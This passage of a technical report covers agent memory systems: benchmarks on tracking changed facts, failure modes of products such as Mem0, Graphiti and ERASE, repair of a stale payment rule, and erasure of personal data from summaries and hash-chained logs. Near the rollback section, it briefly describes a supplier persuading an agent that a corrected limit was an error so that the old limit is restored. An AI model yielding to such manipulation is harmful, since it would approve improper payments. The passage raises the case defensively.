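If a store holds both limits with clear dates, picking the newer one hardly seems to need a language model. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, proposed using ordinary code for that step. They used the benchmark of numbered statements described earlier, in which a higher number overrides a lower one. GPT-4o-mini first listed every statement that matched the question, and then either the model or a short program picked the one with the highest number.

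| Method | Average over four lengths | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists candidates, then picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists candidates, then a program picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

The program added only two points on average and none on the longest list. Most of the improvement came from listing the candidates first, though the prompt and the randomness setting also differed in that comparison. Reddy and Challaram drew the same conclusion and retitled the revised paper *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*. A program is still worth having for payments, because it applies the rule the same way every time and an auditor can read it.

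The rule also has to fit the question. On 45 questions about changed facts from LongMemEval, the method with the program got 26 right and direct answering got 29, a difference that could easily be chance. One question the program method got wrong was about the previous value, but the program returned the newest. An auditor who asks about 10 March needs a rule that picks the limit in force on that date.

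### Following a change through dependent entries

Picking the newest limit doesn't help with entries that depend on it. *MEME* (2026) tests this with 100 simulated histories and six memory systems, all running on GPT-4.1 mini. In *cascade* questions, the history includes a rule for what happens after a change. For example, if the rule gives a supplier that loses preferred status a EUR 50 limit, the right answer after the loss is EUR 50. In *absence* questions, the history has no such rule, so the right answer is that the limit is now uncertain. *Deletion* questions check whether a system stops reporting a fact after the user asks for its removal. A system gets credit only if it also answered correctly before the change, so one that never stored the fact gets no credit.

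The six systems averaged 3% on cascades, 2% on absence and 17% on deletion. Most had stored both the rule and the change, but either the search didn't return the change or the model didn't use it.

The best improvement came from using Claude Opus 4.7 to maintain a single text file. On a subset of 20 histories, this setup scored 32% on cascades, 60% on absence and 80% on deletion. When Opus saved a fact, it also noted what the fact depended on. When something changed, it looked for those notes and rewrote the dependent facts. Using Opus barely helped Mem0 or Graphiti, because both split text into short facts and drop the conditions those facts depend on.

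This cost $1.52 per history, about 23 times the $0.065 cost of running the text file with GPT-4.1 mini. Accuracy on questions about the sequence of past values also fell from 70% to 20%. A company that chose this memory because it handled corrections better might be unable to reconstruct the old limits in an audit.

PACMI is a system that follows dependencies without erasing anything. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, link entries in a graph and give each one of four states. Suppose a risk review ends supplier K's preferred status:

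| Entry | Link to the entry above | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier K is preferred | none | Superseded |
| Supplier K has a EUR 250 tolerance | The status supports it | Needs verification |
| Posted K's February invoice, EUR 180 over | The tolerance was used for it | Historical only |

Entries that don't depend on the status stay active. PACMI keeps all the text and uses the states to rank search results, so a question about February can still bring up the old entries. It also checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact.

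On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best alternative. It answered all the historical questions correctly, while a system that let a model rewrite entries in place got only 42% of them right. Removing the cascade raised PACMI's errors only from 3 to 11, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old entries, so the new evidence nearly always reached the answering model even without the cascade. Removing the check for outdated assumptions had a much larger effect, raising errors from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions that contained such an assumption.

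Wang and colleagues also supplied the dependency links by hand, and no company has such links ready for its existing memory.

The bigger risk is retiring entries that are still valid. The benchmark couldn't test for this, because every entry downstream of a change was affected. Suppose supplier K's tolerance is also in a signed contract. PACMI would still mark the tolerance as needing verification and past uses of it as historical, because it follows each link from the outdated entry without looking for other support. A clerk can confirm one tolerance in minutes, but if a single risk review flagged 300 entries, many valid invoices would be delayed. Truth maintenance systems, the 1970s technique on which PACMI builds, withdraw a conclusion when its justification fails. A memory store could likewise check for any remaining justification before it changes an entry's state.

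### Four systems that fail in different ways

Murshed tested three available memory systems and a reconstruction of a fourth, ERASE, on 150 real facts that had changed. Qwen2.5-14B answered questions using what each system returned. In the harder version of the test, later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, as colleagues do in ordinary messages.

| System | What goes wrong | Correct with full names | Correct with short names |
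|---|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | Returns old and new versions together | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0, older release | Labels an entry as updated but leaves the old text | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0, newer release | No longer compares new statements with old ones | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti | Marks old facts as invalid, then ignores the marks in its search | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| LangMem with GLM-4.6 | Merges old and new values into one chronology | 61.3% | 41.3% |
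| ERASE with Qwen2.5-14B | Deletes valid facts about other people | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | Misses old entries that use another form of the name | 98.0% | 81.3% |

ERASE had the best scores but also the most dangerous failure. It finds the five entries closest to each new statement, and a model keeps, rewrites or deletes each entry. With Qwen2.5-14B it made 147 deletions, and some removed facts about people the new statement didn't mention. For 13.3% of the facts, its search no longer returned any version. In a purchasing department, a new limit for supplier K could cause it to delete the limit for supplier L. Marking the entry as invalid instead would let somebody restore it.

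A stronger model doesn't always help. LangMem did better with the smaller Qwen2.5-14B (83.3% with full names) than with GLM-4.6, which combined the old and new versions of a fact instead of replacing the old one. The Mem0 results also show that an update can remove a correction step without the customer noticing. The test used only 150 facts and one answering model, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere. But a company could run a similar test on its own store after every update by changing a few known facts and asking about them.

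Keeping old versions is safer than overwriting them if the search can distinguish them from current ones. In *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, Zahn and Chana (2026) move a replaced entry to an archive and link it to its successor in both directions. Agents search only the active store, while an auditor can follow the links back from the current value of EUR 100 to the earlier EUR 250.

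### Rolling back the EUR 250 rule

Suppose the EUR 250 rule entered the store on 1 January. On 31 January, a consolidation run copied it into a summary of how to treat preferred suppliers. On 10 February, an agent turned the summary into an approval procedure. Between 15 February and 31 March, that procedure approved 12 payments with price differences. Finance lowered the limit to EUR 100 from 1 March, and the store retired the old rule on 20 March. The procedure had its own copy of the figure, so it kept approving payments until an auditor noticed one on 31 March.

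A full repair has four steps:

1. Block the summary and the procedure, so that no agent can use them during the repair.
2. Follow the links forward from the old rule to the summary, the procedure and the 12 payments.
3. Rebuild the summary with the EUR 100 rule and its other sources, then rebuild the procedure from the new summary and have its owner approve it.
4. Compare each payment with the limit in force on its date.

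Suppose three of the payments date from February, when the EUR 250 limit was correct. Of the nine since 1 March, four have differences below EUR 100 and would have passed under the new limit too. Restoring the entry doesn't recover money already paid, so the other five go to a specialist, who may accept the higher price or ask the supplier for a credit.

The repair can go no further than the links do:

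| Missing link | What gets repaired | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rule to summary | Only the rule | The summary is wrong and the procedure approves more payments |
| Summary to procedure | The rule and the summary | The procedure approves more payments |
| Procedure to payments | All three entries | Nobody knows which payments to check |

The last gap is the easiest to work around, because Finance can search its accounts for payments since 1 March with differences from EUR 100 up to EUR 250. The list will include payments that a specialist properly approved, so checking it takes longer. There is no comparable way to find a summary that rewords the rule and lists no sources. Too many links also cause trouble. If the store lists everything in the agent's context as a source, a rollback will flag hundreds of entries that never used the rule.

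Restoring a backup is no substitute. A copy from 30 January would lack the summary and the procedure, but it would also lack every valid entry since then and still contain the EUR 250 rule.

Deleting the bad entries isn't enough either. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had stored the wrong name for a button in three entries: an observation, a fact derived from it and a short answer. Several repair methods deleted all three, but the agent still couldn't give the right name, and one method produced the wrong name again. The paper's method also reran the affected steps and wrote three corrected entries, and the agent then answered correctly. This is a single example, but it supports rebuilding the summary in step 3 instead of just removing it.

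Rebuilding also requires that the original material still exists. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends keeping an unchangeable source record and treating everything derived from it as replaceable. If the consolidation run had overwritten its sources on 31 January, the company could not rebuild the summary.

Current memory products fall far short of this. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) tested six of them after deletions, corrections and similar events. On one benchmark, between 69.8% and 93.1% of the affected derived entries could still reach an agent, and more than 92% of the actions that followed were stale. None of the six is advertised as repairing derived entries, so these figures mostly reflect the lack of a repair feature. MEMOREPAIR's own repair method assumes a complete record of which entries influenced which.

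*Always-On Agents* lists rollback as a new attack surface. A supplier might persuade an agent that the EUR 100 limit was an error and get the old limit restored. Only the entry's owner should therefore be able to start a rollback, not any agent that reports a problem.

### What deletion has to reach

Suppose the specialist at plant B has left, and the company has to erase the agent's note that this person approved a EUR 140 difference. Deleting the note may leave the specialist's name in a summary, because the software doesn't detect when a detail moves from one memory into another. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that in one test run, a model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 turns of conversation.

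The storage system keeps further copies. Deleted database rows remain on disk in pages marked as free, deleted embeddings remain in index files, and backups contain everything. *Forget the Lineage* also found that Mem0 2.2.1 copies a memory's old text to a history table when somebody deletes the memory. Even an embedding can reveal information, because anyone who has it can embed guesses, such as "the specialist at plant B approved EUR 140", and see which is closest.

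The text may also be in caches of recent answers and saved requests, and in the stores of other agents that read the note. An agent with a surviving copy can later write it back into the shared store. A list of forbidden facts would prevent this, but it would contain the information the company has to erase.

If derived entries are reliably linked to their sources, software can clean them up when a source is deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) compares deleting only the source, which leaves earlier summaries untouched, with a method that retires every summary known to draw on it. If a summary also drew on other sources, the method rebuilds it from those. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes the same for conversation summaries and warns that without rebuilding, deleting one message may mean deleting a whole summary.

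Following links doesn't find every memory that needs deleting, though. *Eternal Sunshine* gives the example of a user who says "I live in Paris" and elsewhere mentions running along the Seine. Neither statement is derived from the other, so deleting the first and everything derived from it leaves the second, which still reveals the city. A looser search would find the remark about the Seine, but it would also return harmless messages that someone would have to filter out.

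When an entry needs both rollback and deletion, the company should trace and repair what the entry caused before deleting it, because the trace starts from the entry and its links.

### Permanent logs and destroyed keys

Complete deletion conflicts with the logs that make audits possible. In a hash chain, each line's fingerprint depends on all the lines before it. If the company removes the line with the specialist's name, every later fingerprint stops matching, and a legitimate deletion looks like tampering. If the company keeps the line, the name stays in the log for as long as the log is kept.

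A partial answer is to encrypt each line with its own key and compute the fingerprints from the encrypted text. To erase a line, the company destroys its key. The chain still verifies, but nobody can read the line. The line also becomes unreadable in backups, as long as they contain only the encrypted text and no copy of the key.

Destroying a key does not erase copies that agents made while the text was readable. Each derived entry would need its own key, which the company destroys along with the source's key, and this again depends on complete links between entries and their sources. *Forget the Lineage* aims for cryptographic erasure that covers derived entries. But if a summary draws on 30 conversations, destroying its key because of one of them also removes what the summary recorded from the other 29, unless the software rebuilds it first. The encryption also has to remain secure for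 as long as the log exists, which could be decades.

Destroying a key also deprives the auditor of evidence. The log will still show that a line existed on 3 March and that nobody has altered it, but the auditor will no longer be able to read it. The company should therefore keep the key until any retention period or legal hold on the line has ended.

Another approach is to keep names out of the log from the start. The line could record that employee 4172 approved a difference of EUR 140, while a separate table links the number to a name. Deleting that table row leaves the approval readable and the chain intact. This works less well at a small plant. If plant B had only one specialist in March, anybody who worked there will know who employee 4172 was.
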